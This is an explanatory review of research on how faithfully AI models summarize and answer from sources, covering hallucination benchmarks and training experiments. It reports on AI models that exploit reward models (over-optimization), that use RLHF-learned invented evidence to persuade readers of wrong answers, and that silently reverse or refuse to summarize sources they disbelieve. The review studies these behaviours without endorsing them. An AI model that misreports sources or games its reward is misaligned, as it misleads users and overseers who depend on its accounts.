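Vectara also has a commercial interest in the results. It sells access to its detector and to a tool that corrects hallucinations, and its announcement of the new dataset ends by recommending both. The articles are private, which keeps developers from training on them but also prevents outsiders from checking the scores. But Vectara's researchers led FaithBench and helped write the FaithJudge study, and both show HHEM performing poorly. Those tests used earlier versions of the detector, while the current ranking uses HHEM-2.3, according to DEV.co's *hallucination leaderboard* page.

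### Do reasoning models do worse?

When Vectara introduced the new dataset, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small and cheap model, had the lowest hallucination rate. Several models that reason at length before answering did much worse. Gemini 3 Pro had a rate of 13.6%, and GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok 4 and DeepSeek-R1 were all above 10%. Vectara had also reported that DeepSeek-R1 hallucinates more than DeepSeek-V3, the same developer's model without built-in reasoning.

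Other tests don't show that reasoning models are generally less faithful. On Vectara's old dataset, o3-mini at its high reasoning setting had a hallucination rate of 0.8%, among the best. The later FaithJudge rankings on the *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* give rates of 6.7% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 9.8% for a later version of DeepSeek-R1, compared with 15.9% for GPT-4o, a non-reasoning model. In *Beware AI's Tall Tales*, a University of Hong Kong comparison of 37 models, GPT-5 in its thinking mode came first, though that ranking combines faithfulness with factuality. Yuan and Zhang also found that models with built-in reasoning tended to write more faithful summaries.

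Reasoning models may have done badly on the new dataset because they draw inferences, which Vectara's instructions forbid. They may also reword more, causing more false alarms from the detector. The hallucination rates alone don't show whether the cause was inference, rewording or ordinary fabrication. The evidence shows only that several reasoning models released by late 2025 did badly on one dataset, according to one detector.

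### FACTS Grounding

Google DeepMind's FACTS Grounding benchmark also tests whether models stick to a document. According to The Decoder's *Google DeepMind launches new AI fact checking benchmark*, the documents run to about 20,000 words, and the tasks include answering questions and rephrasing as well as summarizing. Google DeepMind (2024) also requires responses to be detailed enough to satisfy the user's request, which makes it harder to score well by writing very little. The benchmark averages the scores of several language models, originally GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, that judge the responses.

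When the benchmark launched in December 2024, an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash had the top score, 83.6%. A year later, Google DeepMind (2025) made the benchmark one of four in a wider suite and put Kaggle, a data science platform that Google owns, in charge of testing the models. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) ranks Gemini 3 Pro first across the suite and reports its score on the grounding test as 69.0%, give or take 2.1 points.

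The change from 83.6% to 69.0% isn't evidence of a decline, because the second version of the test uses new judges. The choice of judge can greatly affect the score. When Tamber and colleagues had three models judge the same 511 responses by Gemini 2.0 Flash, one flagged 31 as hallucinated, another 52 and the third 71. But the three judges ranked the tested models in almost the same order, so rankings seem more stable than percentages.

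Rankings vary between benchmarks. Gemini 3 Pro led the FACTS suite but did not make the top 25 on Vectara's leaderboard. The two benchmarks use different documents, tasks and judges, and three of the four FACTS tests measure something other than faithfulness to a document. A developer choosing a model for a particular job would learn more from checking a sample of each model's outputs on that job than from these rankings.

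### Translation measures lean toward accuracy

Automatic measures of translation usually give a single score for overall quality. *Feeding Two Birds or Favoring One?* tested whether these scores favor adequacy or fluency, using 133 pairs of competing systems in which professional translators judged one system more adequate and the other more fluent. The pairs came from five sets of competition data. The table shows how often each measure scored the more adequate system higher, averaged over the five sets.

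| Measure | Preferred the more adequate system |
|---|---|
| Translators' total error score | 86% |
| CometKiwi XXL | 78% |
| BLEU (word overlap) | 71% |
| Comet | 67% |
| MetricX-24 | 64% |
| Gemma 3 (probability of the translation alone) | 38% |
| FluencyX (trained on fluency errors alone) | 22% |

All the standard measures favor adequacy over fluency. Comparisons of individual translations show the same pattern. MetricX-24's score changed by 0.38 for each point of difference in adequacy between translations with the same fluency score, but by only 0.26 for each point of difference in fluency between translations with the same adequacy score.

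The usual way of choosing between measures also favors adequacy. The WMT campaign ranks a measure by how well its ordering of translation systems matches the order from the translators' total error scores. The order of the totals depends mostly on whichever quality varies more between the systems. Suppose three systems lose 1, 3 and 5 points for adequacy errors, and 1.4, 1.2 and 1.0 points for fluency errors. The totals are 2.4, 4.2 and 6.0, which put the systems in the same order as adequacy and the reverse order of fluency. In the WMT data, the variance between systems averaged 0.36 for adequacy and 0.12 for fluency.

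This affects which measures look best. On the original data, CometKiwi XXL ordered 88.9% of pairs correctly, and a version of MetricX that the researchers trained ordered 86.2% correctly. When the researchers replaced the real systems with the artificial ones described earlier, which vary about as much in fluency as in adequacy, MetricX ordered 83.3% correctly and CometKiwi XXL 80.5%.

That doesn't make the artificial test the fairer one. Shayegh and Kazemi gave up the aim of removing the bias, which Shayegh had pursued in the earlier study. Competition systems are a small, selected sample, and nobody knows how much translation systems in general vary in each quality, so there is no neutral balance to restore. They also found that the artificial systems behave unlike real ones. They propose keeping the real systems, giving some more weight than others, and letting the user choose the balance

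$$\beta = \frac{\sigma_a^2}{\sigma_a^2 + \sigma_f^2},$$

where σ_a² and σ_f² are the weighted variances of the systems' adequacy and fluency scores. A β of 0.5 means that the systems vary equally in both. The average variances above give about 0.75. Changing β reordered several versions of MetricX and a related measure, xCOMET, on Chinese-to-English data from 2023, but hardly affected their order on English-to-German data from 2024.

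The lean toward adequacy is compatible with the common worry that evaluation rewards fluent text at the expense of accurate text. That worry is mainly about evaluators who give a single overall judgment, often without checking the source closely, whereas the WMT scores come from professional translators who compare each translation with its source and mark the errors.

Most of the automatic measures also favor adequacy less than the translators' total does. Some may therefore give fluency more weight than the translators did, although random errors in a measure would also move its figure toward 50%.

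FluencyX scores a translation without access to the source, so it can't check faithfulness. It still ordered about 70% of all system pairs the same way as the translators' total, because the more fluent system is usually also the more accurate one. A measure's rankings of systems can therefore match people's fairly well even if the measure can't detect a fluent fabrication. That weakness matters more when developers use such measures as training rewards.

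### Why a leaderboard can't isolate fluency training

Suppose a company trains its next model to write more smoothly, and the hallucination rate on Vectara's leaderboard rises from 4% to 7%. The new model will usually differ from the old one in other ways too, and those could explain the increase. The leaderboard has no fluency score, so we wouldn't know whether the new summaries read better. If the new model copies less from the source, some of the increase could also be faithful paraphrases wrongly flagged as hallucinations.

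Both models were also instructed to use only the passage. A model might follow that instruction but embellish when a user simply asks for a summary. In that case, the leaderboard would not detect any harm that fluency training did to the model's ordinary behavior.

A better test would have one model summarize the same articles before and after fluency training. Researchers could measure fluency, copying and faithfulness, and ask people to check a sample of both the summaries the detector passed and those it flagged.

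## Training experiments: summarizers that learn from human preferences

OpenAI researchers came close to running such a test in 2019 and 2020, when they trained summarizers on people's choices between summaries and compared them with models that had not had this training. People chose on overall quality rather than fluency alone, as in most preference training. Both experiments produced a summarizer that was more accurate than the model it started from. The 2019 model became more accurate by copying whole sentences, while the larger of the two 2020 models did so without copying more than before. A 2026 study suggests that preference training can make summaries less accurate, but it relies on automatic measures. A modest change in how often raters notice fabrications can reverse the effect of training.

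### What imitation teaches

Preference training usually starts with a model that has learned to imitate human-written summaries, so the model's initial faithfulness depends partly on those summaries. For *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Google researchers had three trained annotators check five summaries of each of 500 BBC articles, one from each of four imitation-trained models and one by the journalist. Depending on the model, 73% to 79% of the models' summaries contained at least one word that all three annotators marked as unsupported, as did 77% of the journalists' summaries.

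Each "summary" in this collection is the sentence a journalist wrote to introduce the article, so it often contains facts that the rest of the article doesn't repeat. One article reports that Zac Goldsmith had won the Conservative nomination for mayor of London. Its introduction mentions the year of the election, 2016, but the rest of the article doesn't. A model trained on such introductions also gave the correct year, but it called the candidate Zac Goldwin and described him as seeking the Labour nomination.

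Journalists usually know the facts they add, but a model that has learned to add facts often lacks the information to get them right. More than 90% of the models' additions were false.

Imitating the journalists doesn't explain every error, because the models misrepresented something in the article in 17% to 20% of their summaries, while the journalists did so in 7%. Pretraining on ordinary text, which builds fluency, also seems to have improved faithfulness. Of two models with nearly the same design, the pretrained one wrote faithful summaries 27% of the time, and the one that started from random parameters did so 21% of the time.

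Stiennon and colleagues found a similar problem in the CNN and Daily Mail summaries that many researchers use for training. They examined 20 cases in which raters had strongly preferred an article's first three sentences to its reference summary. Ten of the 20 references contained information that wasn't in the article, and 13 left out a key point, often because the writer assumed readers had seen the headline. These were the worst cases out of 143, so such flaws are presumably less common in typical references.

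Imitation can still add fabrications in newer models. *Hallucination Detection-Guided Preference Optimization for Clinical Summarization* (2026) reports that its best method left 15 hallucinations in a test of Llama 3.1 8B. That was about 48% fewer than the model produced without task-specific training, and 74% fewer than after supervised fine-tuning. These percentages imply that fine-tuning had roughly doubled the count, from about 29 to about 58.

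### Copying as a route to accuracy

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, started with a version of GPT-2 that had 774 million parameters. For each Reddit post or news article, a labeler picked the best of four summaries. The team collected 60,000 labels for each kind of text, and kept showing labelers summaries from the latest version of the model as training went on. They instructed labelers to favor summaries that accurately stated the important points and to count it against a summary if it included information absent from the text, but gave no instructions about copying.

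The team ran preference training in two ways, starting either from GPT-2 or from a version of it already trained to imitate human-written summaries. The researchers themselves then checked summaries of 30 texts from each dataset. They counted a summary as accurate if the text supported every statement in it.

| Training after pretraining | Accurate, Reddit posts | Accurate, news articles |
|---|---|---|
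| None | 6 of 30 | 6 of 30 |
| Preferences only | 26 of 30 | 29 of 30 |
| Imitation only | 8 of 30 | 19 of 30 |
| Imitation, then preferences | 11 of 30 | 20 of 30 |

The paper's text reports accuracies of 90% and 95% for the model trained on preferences alone, although 26 and 29 out of 30 are 87% and 97%. With samples this small, the differences between 8 and 11 and between 19 and 20 could easily be due to chance, so preference training after imitation had no clear effect on accuracy. The jump from 6 to 26 is far too large to be due to chance.

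The model trained on preferences alone was accurate because it copied. It copied whole sentences 71% of the time on Reddit and 98% on news, compared with 6% and 30% for the model that began with imitation. The copying was selective. Its summaries repeated the first three words of a Reddit post 28% of the time overall, but only 0.2% of the time when the post opened with a greeting or a filler word such as "so".

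The models that paraphrased did it badly, often swapping names or combining sentences into something false. Ziegler and colleagues write that the models without preference training produced "natural, plausible-looking summaries that are often lies". Despite this plausibility, labelers preferred the copying model to the imitation-trained one for 97% of Reddit posts and 80% of news articles.

One explanation Ziegler and colleagues offer for the copying is that it may be the easiest way to be accurate. GPT-2 already copied some of the time, and its summaries were accurate when it did. Labelers rewarded accuracy, so training made copying more common.

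But this doesn't explain why, for 97% of Reddit posts, labelers preferred the post's first three sentences to the author's own summary. The other explanation is that some labelers judged accuracy quickly by checking whether a summary's sentences were copied from the post. Copied sentences are easy to spot, and new labels arrived so constantly that the team had difficulty catching labelers who checked nothing else.

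The labelers' standards differed from the researchers'. When picking the best of four Reddit summaries, two researchers agreed 61% of the time, while a researcher and a labeler agreed only 38% or 46% of the time (the paper gives both figures). Choosing at random would give 25% agreement.

The 2020 experiment supports the shortcut explanation for Reddit posts, because its better-trained labelers gave poor scores to summaries that just repeated a post's opening. But for news articles, those labelers also preferred an article's first three sentences to the reference summary, and the researchers who reviewed their choices generally agreed.

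Labelers who take this shortcut and reward copying discourage fabrication, but they also reject faithful paraphrases. A model trained on their choices therefore gets little practice at paraphrasing accurately.

The drift penalty keeps a model close to its starting point, which may explain why the model copied less when it began with imitation. But the two starting models repeated the text's first three words in their summaries about equally often, which is a rough measure of copying.

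### Closer work with raters

Stiennon and colleagues, whose 2020 team included several of the same people, tried to bring the labelers' standards into line with their own. They collected choices in large batches instead of continuously, which gave them time to check quality. They trained the labelers, answered questions in a shared chat room, discussed disagreements by video call and dismissed the weakest performers. Before seeing a post, labelers wrote down what they took each summary to mean, which exposed ambiguities that the labelers might have missed after reading the post. When choosing between two summaries, labelers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, about as often as researchers agreed with each other (73%).

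The labelers' instructions listed six qualities in rough order of importance, and accuracy came third, after capturing the essence of the post and being clear. In one hard case, a woman wrote that she was anxious about shopping for a wedding dress, because her mother had left when she was 14 and she feared crying in front of her future mother-in-law. One summary said she had doubts about trying on dresses, which she hadn't said. The other was accurate but mentioned only the fear of crying and causing offense. Four labelers chose the inaccurate summary and three the accurate one. Those four may have noticed the error but judged the omission worse.

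Even so, preference training raised scores on all four qualities labelers rated: coverage, accuracy, coherence and overall quality. Coverage improved the most. The larger model, with 6.7 billion parameters, got the top overall score for 45% of its summaries, compared with 20% for its imitation-trained counterpart and 23% for summaries Reddit users wrote.

The preference-trained models wrote longer summaries, which accounted for about a third of the larger model's advantage over its imitation-trained counterpart when labelers compared each with the human-written summaries. Copying doesn't explain the larger model's gain. Stiennon and colleagues measured how many of a summary's word pairs also appeared in the post in the same order. Preference training lowered this share slightly for the larger model, from 48.9% to 46.0%, but raised it from 49.0% to 53.3% for the smaller one.

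All the models already scored high on coherence, which may help explain why accuracy improved. When every summary reads well, raters have little reason to choose based on fluency, so they rely more on content.

The accuracy ratings came from labelers the same team had hired and trained. If those labelers tended to miss certain errors, the training would have rewarded those errors and the ratings would not have revealed them. This risk was fairly low because the posts were at most 512 tokens long and the summaries at most 48, which made them far easier to check than a summary of a two-hour meeting.

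The experiment also doesn't separate the effect of preference training from that of better data. The imitation-trained models learned from summaries that Reddit users had written quickly, while the preference-trained ones also learned from thousands of hours of careful labeling. A fair comparison would have required labelers to spend as much time writing good summaries to imitate, which Stiennon and colleagues considered too expensive.

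### What the reward model rewarded

In one test of their reward models, Stiennon and colleagues reversed the roles of the people in a summary, so that the wrong person did or said something. The altered summary could read as well as the original, so a reader often needed the source post to detect the swap. The larger reward model scored the original higher 97% of the time, and the smaller one 93%.

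Unlike a swapped role, an invented detail such as the cracks in the Mill Road bridge may not contradict the source. The closest test of invented content gave mixed results. The researchers took human-written summaries of posts from a part of Reddit where people share embarrassing stories and don't ask for advice, and added "What should I do?" to the end. The smaller reward model scored the version with the made-up question higher 66% of the time, perhaps because so many of its training posts did ask for advice. The larger model scored the version without the question higher 75% of the time.

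Both reward models were also biased toward longer summaries. When people edited summaries to improve them, the larger reward model scored the improved version higher 83% of the time, compared with 84% for human judges. When the improvement made the summary shorter, the figures were 63% for the model and 76% for the judges. An appendix gives slightly different figures with the same pattern. This bias matters for faithfulness because deleting an invented detail shortens a summary. *Uncovering Factor Level Preferences to Improve Human-Model Alignment* (2024) also reports that training on a single preference score can lead to overly long outputs that only appear to match human preferences better.

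A reward model that tracks faithfulness more closely should produce a more faithful summarizer, but evidence for this is scarce. Gooding and Mansoor trained summarizers with reward models that differed widely in how well they tracked expert ratings of faithfulness, but scored the resulting summaries only by word overlap with reference summaries, which is a poor measure of fabrication.

### Training too hard against the reward model

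If the drift penalty is too weak, a model can raise its score during training by exploiting the reward model's mistakes. Researchers call this over-optimization.

Stiennon and colleagues trained a series of summarizers against an earlier reward model, varying the strength of the drift penalty. Light training produced summaries that labelers liked better. With heavier training, labelers' opinions fell further below the reward model's predictions, and eventually higher scores from the model went with worse summaries.

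The team measured drift by averaging the log ratio in the drift penalty. The average was 14 for the final large model, 18 for the small one, and about 250 for the most over-optimized model. One of that model's summaries begins, "landlord stubbornly postponees gettin fridge repair despite tried reasonable compromise offer???" The human-written summary of the same post mentions a broken fridge and several discussions with the landlord, but no compromise offer. The model's summaries of posts about a roommate's rent and a job search contain similar "reasonable compromise" phrases.

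Extreme over-optimization therefore produced barely readable summaries rather than fluent fabrications, though Stiennon and colleagues note that the summaries still conveyed the rough gist of the posts. Developers would notice such a failure at once and could strengthen the penalty or stop training earlier. A summarizer that had drifted less, and still wrote well while exploiting the reward model's mistakes, would be harder to catch. The researchers tracked only overall preference as training intensified, so we don't know whether accuracy declined before fluency did.

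### How often raters must notice a fabrication

Preference training could either encourage or suppress fabrication, depending on whether raters notice it. Suppose a rater compares the fluent bridge summary with the made-up cracks to the clumsy but accurate one, using invented scores for illustration. The fluent summary gains 1 point for style, so it wins if the rater misses the fabrication. If the rater notices, the fluent summary loses 3 points and ends up 2 points behind.

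Suppose also that raters choose as the reward model's loss function assumes, with σ converting a difference in points into a probability. A rater who misses the fabrication prefers the fluent summary with probability σ(1), or 73%. One who notices it does so with probability σ(−2), or 12%. If a share q of raters notice, the overall probability of choosing the fabrication is

$$P = (1-q)\,\sigma(1) + q\,\sigma(-2) \approx 0.731 - 0.612\,q.$$

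This is above 50% whenever q is below about 38%. If 20% of raters notice, 61% of choices still favor the fabrication.

Training can turn such a mild preference into a strong one. The factor by which the best possible model scales an output's starting probability is exp(r/β), where r is the output's reward. A reward model that predicts the raters' choices perfectly would score the two summaries log(P/(1 − P)) apart. Training therefore multiplies the odds of writing the fabricated summary, relative to the faithful one, by

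$$\exp\left(\frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{P}{1-P}\right).$$

The table uses β = 0.1.

| Raters who notice | Choices favoring the fabrication | Change in its odds over the faithful summary |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 73% | Multiplied by about 22,000 |
| 20% | 61% | Multiplied by about 80 |
| 40% | 49% | Divided by about 1.7 |
| 60% | 36% | Divided by about 270 |
| 100% | 12% | Divided by about 490 million |

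Suppose the starting model writes the faithful summary ten times as often as the fabricated one. If 20% of raters notice the fabrication, the trained model writes the fabricated summary about eight times as often as the faithful one. If 60% notice, it writes the faithful summary about 2,700 times as often as the fabricated one.

The calculation assumes that the reward model reproduces the raters' average choice exactly and that training finds the best possible model. Real training may fall well short. In a simpler task where Ziegler and colleagues could estimate the optimum, their usual amount of training left a significant gap, though longer training largely closed it. But Stiennon and colleagues used a weaker penalty (β = 0.05), which would square every factor in the table.

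The 38% threshold also depends on the invented points. If style were worth 2 points instead of 1, raters would have to notice the fabrication 62% of the time. Punishing fabrications more harshly would lower the threshold only to about 32%, even if raters rejected every fabrication they noticed. A developer whose raters miss most fabrications would therefore gain more by giving them time and help to find the errors than by telling them to be stricter. Careful checkers of story summaries, who found 58% to 83% of the known errors, would be well above the threshold, but hurried raters may not be.

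The biggest simplification is that the model chooses between only two summaries. If it can also write one that is both fluent and faithful, the fabrication has no advantage in style over that summary, and every rater who notices the fabrication makes it less likely to be preferred. Even if only 20% of raters notice, raters overall choose the fabrication 41% of the time, and training divides the odds that the model writes it rather than the fluent, faithful summary by about 39. Stiennon and colleagues' larger model could often write a fluent, faithful summary of a Reddit post, and their labelers read the posts, which may be why its accuracy improved.

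### A newer test with automatic measures

Ye, Santos-Rodriguez and Simpson (2026) got a less favorable result in *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics*. They compared three models before and after training on people's overall preferences between summaries of Reddit posts. BART and GPT-J had previously learned by imitation. Llama 3.2 was the released version, which had already had some general preference training. They used two programs, AlignScore and FactCC, to estimate how well the posts supported the summaries.

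| Model | AlignScore before | AlignScore after | FactCC before | FactCC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART (0.4 billion parameters) | 84.9 | 73.1 | 43.2 | 41.5 |
| GPT-J (6 billion) | 89.6 | 81.5 | 30.9 | 34.1 |
| Llama 3.2 (3 billion) | 91.4 | 90.2 | 73.7 | 64.1 |

AlignScore fell for all three models, but FactCC rose for GPT-J. The measures also differ on which model declined most. AlignScore shows a large drop for BART and almost none for Llama, while FactCC shows the reverse.

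These scores may partly reflect changes in style. If preference training made the summaries longer, as it did in 2020, each summary would have contained more statements that the programs could mark down. The programs may also have marked down freer paraphrases. The small drop for Llama is especially hard to interpret because, in Tamber and colleagues' tests, AlignScore was often little better than guessing on newer models' summaries.

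BART also scored lower on BARTScore, which Ye and colleagues used to measure coherence, falling from −3.48 to −3.95 (higher is better). Its decline therefore doesn't look like a trade of faithfulness for fluency, and the training may simply have damaged this small model.

The better evidence for a conflict comes from comparing human-preference training with Ye and colleagues' own method, which trains on automatic factuality scores instead of human choices. Their method produced higher AlignScore and FactCC scores for every model. Yet when GPT-4o mini judged overall quality on 500 posts, summaries from their method won only 39% to 43% of the comparisons. Its explanations suggest that it favored more detailed summaries, and the new method tended to leave details out. An overall judgment can therefore favor summaries that score lower for factuality, even when the judge is instructed to consider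 factuality. But some of the omitted details may have been accurate and useful, which would be a good reason to prefer the summaries that included them.

Evidence from human evaluations is limited. *Model-based Preference Optimization in Abstractive Summarization without Human Feedback* (2024) reports that people liked a DPO-trained model's summaries about as often as a rival method's, but found them significantly less consistent with the source. The evaluation covered only 100 Reddit posts, which the researchers chose from those where AlignScore rated one model's summary above 0.5 and the other's at or below 0.5. The result shows that people can like two sets of summaries equally even when one is less faithful, but because of how the posts were selected, we can't tell how often this happens on ordinary posts.

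## Training experiments: chat models followed through each stage

Chat models go through the same kinds of training as the summarizers in the previous section, but on a much wider range of requests. Developers first train them to imitate good responses to instructions (instruction tuning). They then use preference training, and many finish with reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. Researchers have measured losses of faithfulness at each stage, though not in every model. None of the experiments rewarded fluency alone, and the losses seem to come from practice on requests that have no source, rewards for plausible arguments, pressure to avoid false or harmful statements, and rewards that depend only on the final answer.

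### Instruction tuning

In *Dancing in Chains*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained LLaMA-7B, an early open model from Meta, in two steps. They first trained it to answer questions and write summaries from given passages, then to follow general instructions using about 257,000 public examples, including people's conversations with chatbots.

After the second step, GPT-4's rating of how well the model followed instructions rose from 0.30 to 0.74. On tasks that involve rewording a passage, such as summaries and full-sentence answers, the model's faithfulness score fell from 0.82 to 0.55. The fall was much smaller when the model only had to copy a short answer from the passage. On the rewording tasks, the overlap between the model's outputs and the reference answers hardly changed (0.34 before, 0.32 after), so a developer who tracked only overlap would have missed the decline.

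The general examples had much longer responses than the first step's summaries and answers, and the model began to write longer outputs, which leave more room for unsupported statements. Wu and colleagues therefore scored two groups of outputs separately, those no longer than the reference and those more than 100 tokens longer. Faithfulness fell substantially in both groups, but more in the longer one, so length can explain only part of the decline.

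Another part of the drop in faithfulness scores could come from a change of style, because the scores came from SummaC, which may have marked down accurate paraphrases. No human raters checked the outputs.

The design of the experiment may also explain any real loss. Wu and colleagues left examples with source passages out of the second step to keep the two kinds of data separate. The model was then trained a quarter of a million times to answer without a source. It may have lost the ability to answer from one because it was no longer trained to do so.

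The reverse experiment fits this explanation. It started with Vicuna-7B, a version of LLaMA-7B already trained on chatbot conversations. After further training only on tasks with passages, the model became more faithful but worse at following general instructions. When the training mixed the two kinds of examples, the model kept most of both abilities.

| Further training of Vicuna-7B | Faithfulness when rewording | Following instructions |
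|---|---|---|
| None | 0.43 | 0.79 |
| Tasks with passages only | 0.82 | 0.49 |
| Both kinds of task, mixed | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Mixed, then RESET | 0.85 | 0.76 |
| Mixed, then RESET with fewer, better examples | 0.92 | 0.77 |

Wu and colleagues propose a remedy called RESET. The mixed model writes several responses to each training request, and automatic judges score them. For tasks with a passage, the total score is the task performance score plus twice the faithfulness score. The researchers keep the best response to each request and train the model on 8,000 of these. A stricter version, which samples more responses and keeps only 2,000 examples, worked better.

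SummaC helped select those examples and was also used to score the result, so some of the gain may reflect features that SummaC scores highly. The score also rose from 0.80 to 0.95 on a collection of long summaries that the model had never trained on, but this was measured with SummaC too. The result for plain mixing matters more here because it suggests that instruction tuning need not reduce faithfulness much if the examples include enough tasks with a source.

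### Preference training and persuasive errors

Preference training can also teach a model to make its errors more convincing. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) had a model answer two-choice questions about passages of about 5,000 tokens and argue for its answers.

The researchers started with a version of Llama 2 7B that had learned to imitate people's answers and arguments, and trained it against one of two reward models. The task-specific reward model predicted how people would judge such arguments. The general one predicted votes on Chatbot Arena, a public website where users compare two chatbots' responses.

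The researchers then hired 35 readers, all native English speakers, to judge the model's answers from before and after this training. Readers could see the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. They earned $3 for a correct decision and $1.50 for a wrong one.

| | Task-specific reward: before | After | General reward: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readers' decisions that were wrong | 42.9% | 58.5% | 40.8% | 48.2% |
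| Wrong answers that readers accepted | 41.0% | 65.1% | 46.7% | 70.2% |

Readers approved of the model's answers more often after training, by 6.0 points with the task-specific reward and 9.4 with the general one, but the answers were hardly more correct. After the task-specific training, readers' error rate was above the 50% expected from guessing between two options.

In the three minutes allowed, a person reading 240 words a minute gets through about 700 words, but a 5,000-token passage has roughly 3,700. Readers therefore had to search for the relevant part or trust the argument. They used the full three minutes both before and after training, so reduced effort doesn't explain the extra errors.

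The model invented evidence both before and after preference training. Before training, the invented evidence was often irrelevant, and the model's arguments sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other. After training, the arguments were more consistent and the invented evidence looked more relevant. In one argument about the finances of open-access journals, the model defended a wrong answer with quotations full of economic statistics, which Wen and colleagues describe as fabricated. A reader agreed with the answer and cited the statistics as the reason.

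The people whose judgments were used for the task-specific reward had no time limit, so hurried raters can't be the whole explanation. The problem may have been the reward model itself. The paper lists the question, the options and the argument as its inputs, but not the passage. If that list is complete, the reward model could not distinguish real quotations from invented ones and could only reward arguments that seemed right. But the list may be abbreviated, since it also omits the passage from the answering model's input, even though Wen and colleagues describe that model quoting real fragments of the text.

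In a further test, the researchers rewarded the model only for choosing the correct answer. It became more accurate, and readers' acceptance of its wrong answers rose much less. This suggests that the original reward caused the problem, rather than reinforcement learning itself.

These results complicate the earlier calculation of how many raters must notice a fabrication, which treated the share who notice as fixed. With the task-specific reward, readers withheld approval from 59% of wrong answers before training and 35% afterward. Training against an imperfect reward can therefore make errors harder to catch and the next round of human ratings less reliable.

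The same could happen with summaries of long documents. A rater would have to check every statement instead of a single answer, probably in a similar hurry, although a summary doesn't usually argue for its own accuracy. Stiennon and colleagues' raters, by contrast, only had to read short Reddit posts. Wen and colleagues measured whether the answers were correct, not how many statements in the arguments were supported by the passage, so their figures are not fabrication rates.

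### Sources that the model disbelieves

A model may also misreport a source because the source conflicts with what the model learned in training. Zahraei, Singh and colleagues tested this in *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) with 940 pairs of documents. The documents in a pair share about 264 words of text, written in the style of an institutional report, that present a claim as the conclusion of a large study. Only the claim differs. In one pair, the first document concludes that infants should sleep on their backs, and the second that they sleep most safely on their stomachs.

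The researchers asked 22 models, or versions of models, to summarize each document in one sentence. They call the difference between the two faithfulness rates the FaithGap:

$$\text{FaithGap} = \text{FaithRate}(\text{agreeable sources}) - \text{FaithRate}(\text{disbelieved sources}).$$

A summary counts as faithful if it reports the claim at full strength, even if it adds a separate note that the claim could be wrong. It counts as unfaithful if it weakens or corrects the claim, calls it false, or treats the document as fiction. Refusing to summarize also counts as unfaithful. The most misleading failure is silent inversion, in which the summary reverses the source's claim without any sign of the change. For example, a model might summarize the second infant document as "A large study confirms that infants should sleep on their backs." The advice is sound, but an inspector relying on such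 summaries to find leaflets with dangerous advice would miss this one.

For four models, Zahraei and colleagues could test the versions the developers had saved after each training stage. The final stage was reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers.

| Model | Agreeable sources: after imitation | After DPO | Disbelieved sources: after imitation | After DPO | After the final stage |
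|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu-3 8B | 95.9% | 96.2% | 89.6% | 70.1% | 73.2% |
| Tulu-3 70B | 97.1% | 96.7% | 92.9% | 65.5% | 65.2% |
| OLMo-3 7B | 99.3% | 98.1% | 94.3% | 86.8% | 86.8% |
| OLMo-3 32B | 98.9% | 96.6% | 86.6% | 71.9% | 75.9% |

In Tulu-3 70B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, the FaithGap rose from 4.2 points after imitation to 31.2 after DPO. Almost all of the increase came from lower faithfulness to disbelieved sources. Faithfulness to agreeable sources stayed near its maximum, so a test that used only ordinary news articles would probably have shown no problem.

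The largest changes came on health misinformation, false science and social stereotypes. On disbelieved sources about these subjects, Tulu-3 70B's faithfulness fell from 90.9% to 36.3% with DPO, while silent inversion rose from 6.2% to 46.9%. Hedging, such as writing that a study "claims" a result that the source says it confirmed, rose only from 2.3% to 4.9%. Silent inversion was already more common than hedging on these subjects before DPO, although Zahraei and colleagues describe DPO as shifting the typical failure from hedging to silent inversion.

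A language model, Qwen-2.5 32B, judged whether each output was faithful. On a sample of 100 outputs, its verdict always matched the majority verdict of five human annotators. Automatic judges did far worse on FaithBench, but this task is easier because the judge has to look for only one claim in a one-sentence summary. A sample of 100 can't rule out an error rate of a few percent, but errors that small couldn't produce a gap of 31 points.

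The FaithGap also combines refusals, which don't mislead readers about the source, with silent inversions, which do. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest gap of any model when simply asked for a summary, at 32.3 points. But on health, science and stereotype claims, it refused 46.6% of disbelieved sources and silently inverted only 1.3%. Claude is also the main exception to the high scores on agreeable sources. When asked to reason before summarizing, it was faithful to only 42.4% of them, because it often treated the documents as parodies or thought experiments.

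A more explicit instruction often helped. When the researchers told models to report only what the document states and to add no knowledge or judgment of their own, GPT-4o's faithfulness to disbelieved sources rose from 78.6% to 96.1%, and that of Tulu-3 70B after DPO rose from 65.5% to 77.2%. These models could evidently write faithful summaries in many cases where they had not by default. But the instruction made Gemma-3 12B less faithful, because it also stopped the model from reporting the claim and adding a separate warning.

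The test documents are artificial, and silent inversion seems to be much rarer with ordinary writing. Zahraei and colleagues had seven models summarize 328 real Reddit posts containing health misinformation. When the models did not reason first, they were unfaithful to 37% to 46% of the posts. But only two of all 4,592 responses, with and without reasoning, were silent inversions. Most of the failures were hedges. The scoring may be too strict here, since adding "the post claims" to someone's medical theory is often careful attribution.

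### How much of the gap comes from safety training

Zahraei and colleagues attribute much of the gap to safety training, which teaches models to avoid spreading harmful content. To test this, they trained Llama-3.1 8B on the Tulu-3 data with and without the examples a classifier had marked as safety-related. They repeated some of the remaining examples to keep the amount of training the same.

| Training data | FaithGap after imitation | Added by DPO | FaithGap after DPO |
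|---|---|---|---|
| All examples | 9.7 points | 12.1 | 21.8 |
| Without safety examples | 8.7 points | 11.5 | 20.2 |

Removing the safety examples lowered the models' post-DPO score on safety tests from 80.1 to 48.4, but it reduced the gap by only 1.6 points. DPO widened the gap almost as much without those examples as with them.

This average combines two opposite effects. On health misinformation, false science and stereotypes, removing the examples made summaries more faithful, by 2.2 points after imitation and 7.5 after DPO. On false statements about math and ordinary facts, removing them made summaries slightly less faithful. So safety training contributes to unfaithful summaries on sensitive subjects, but 7.5 points is small compared with the average gap of 30.7 points that the 22 models showed on those subjects.

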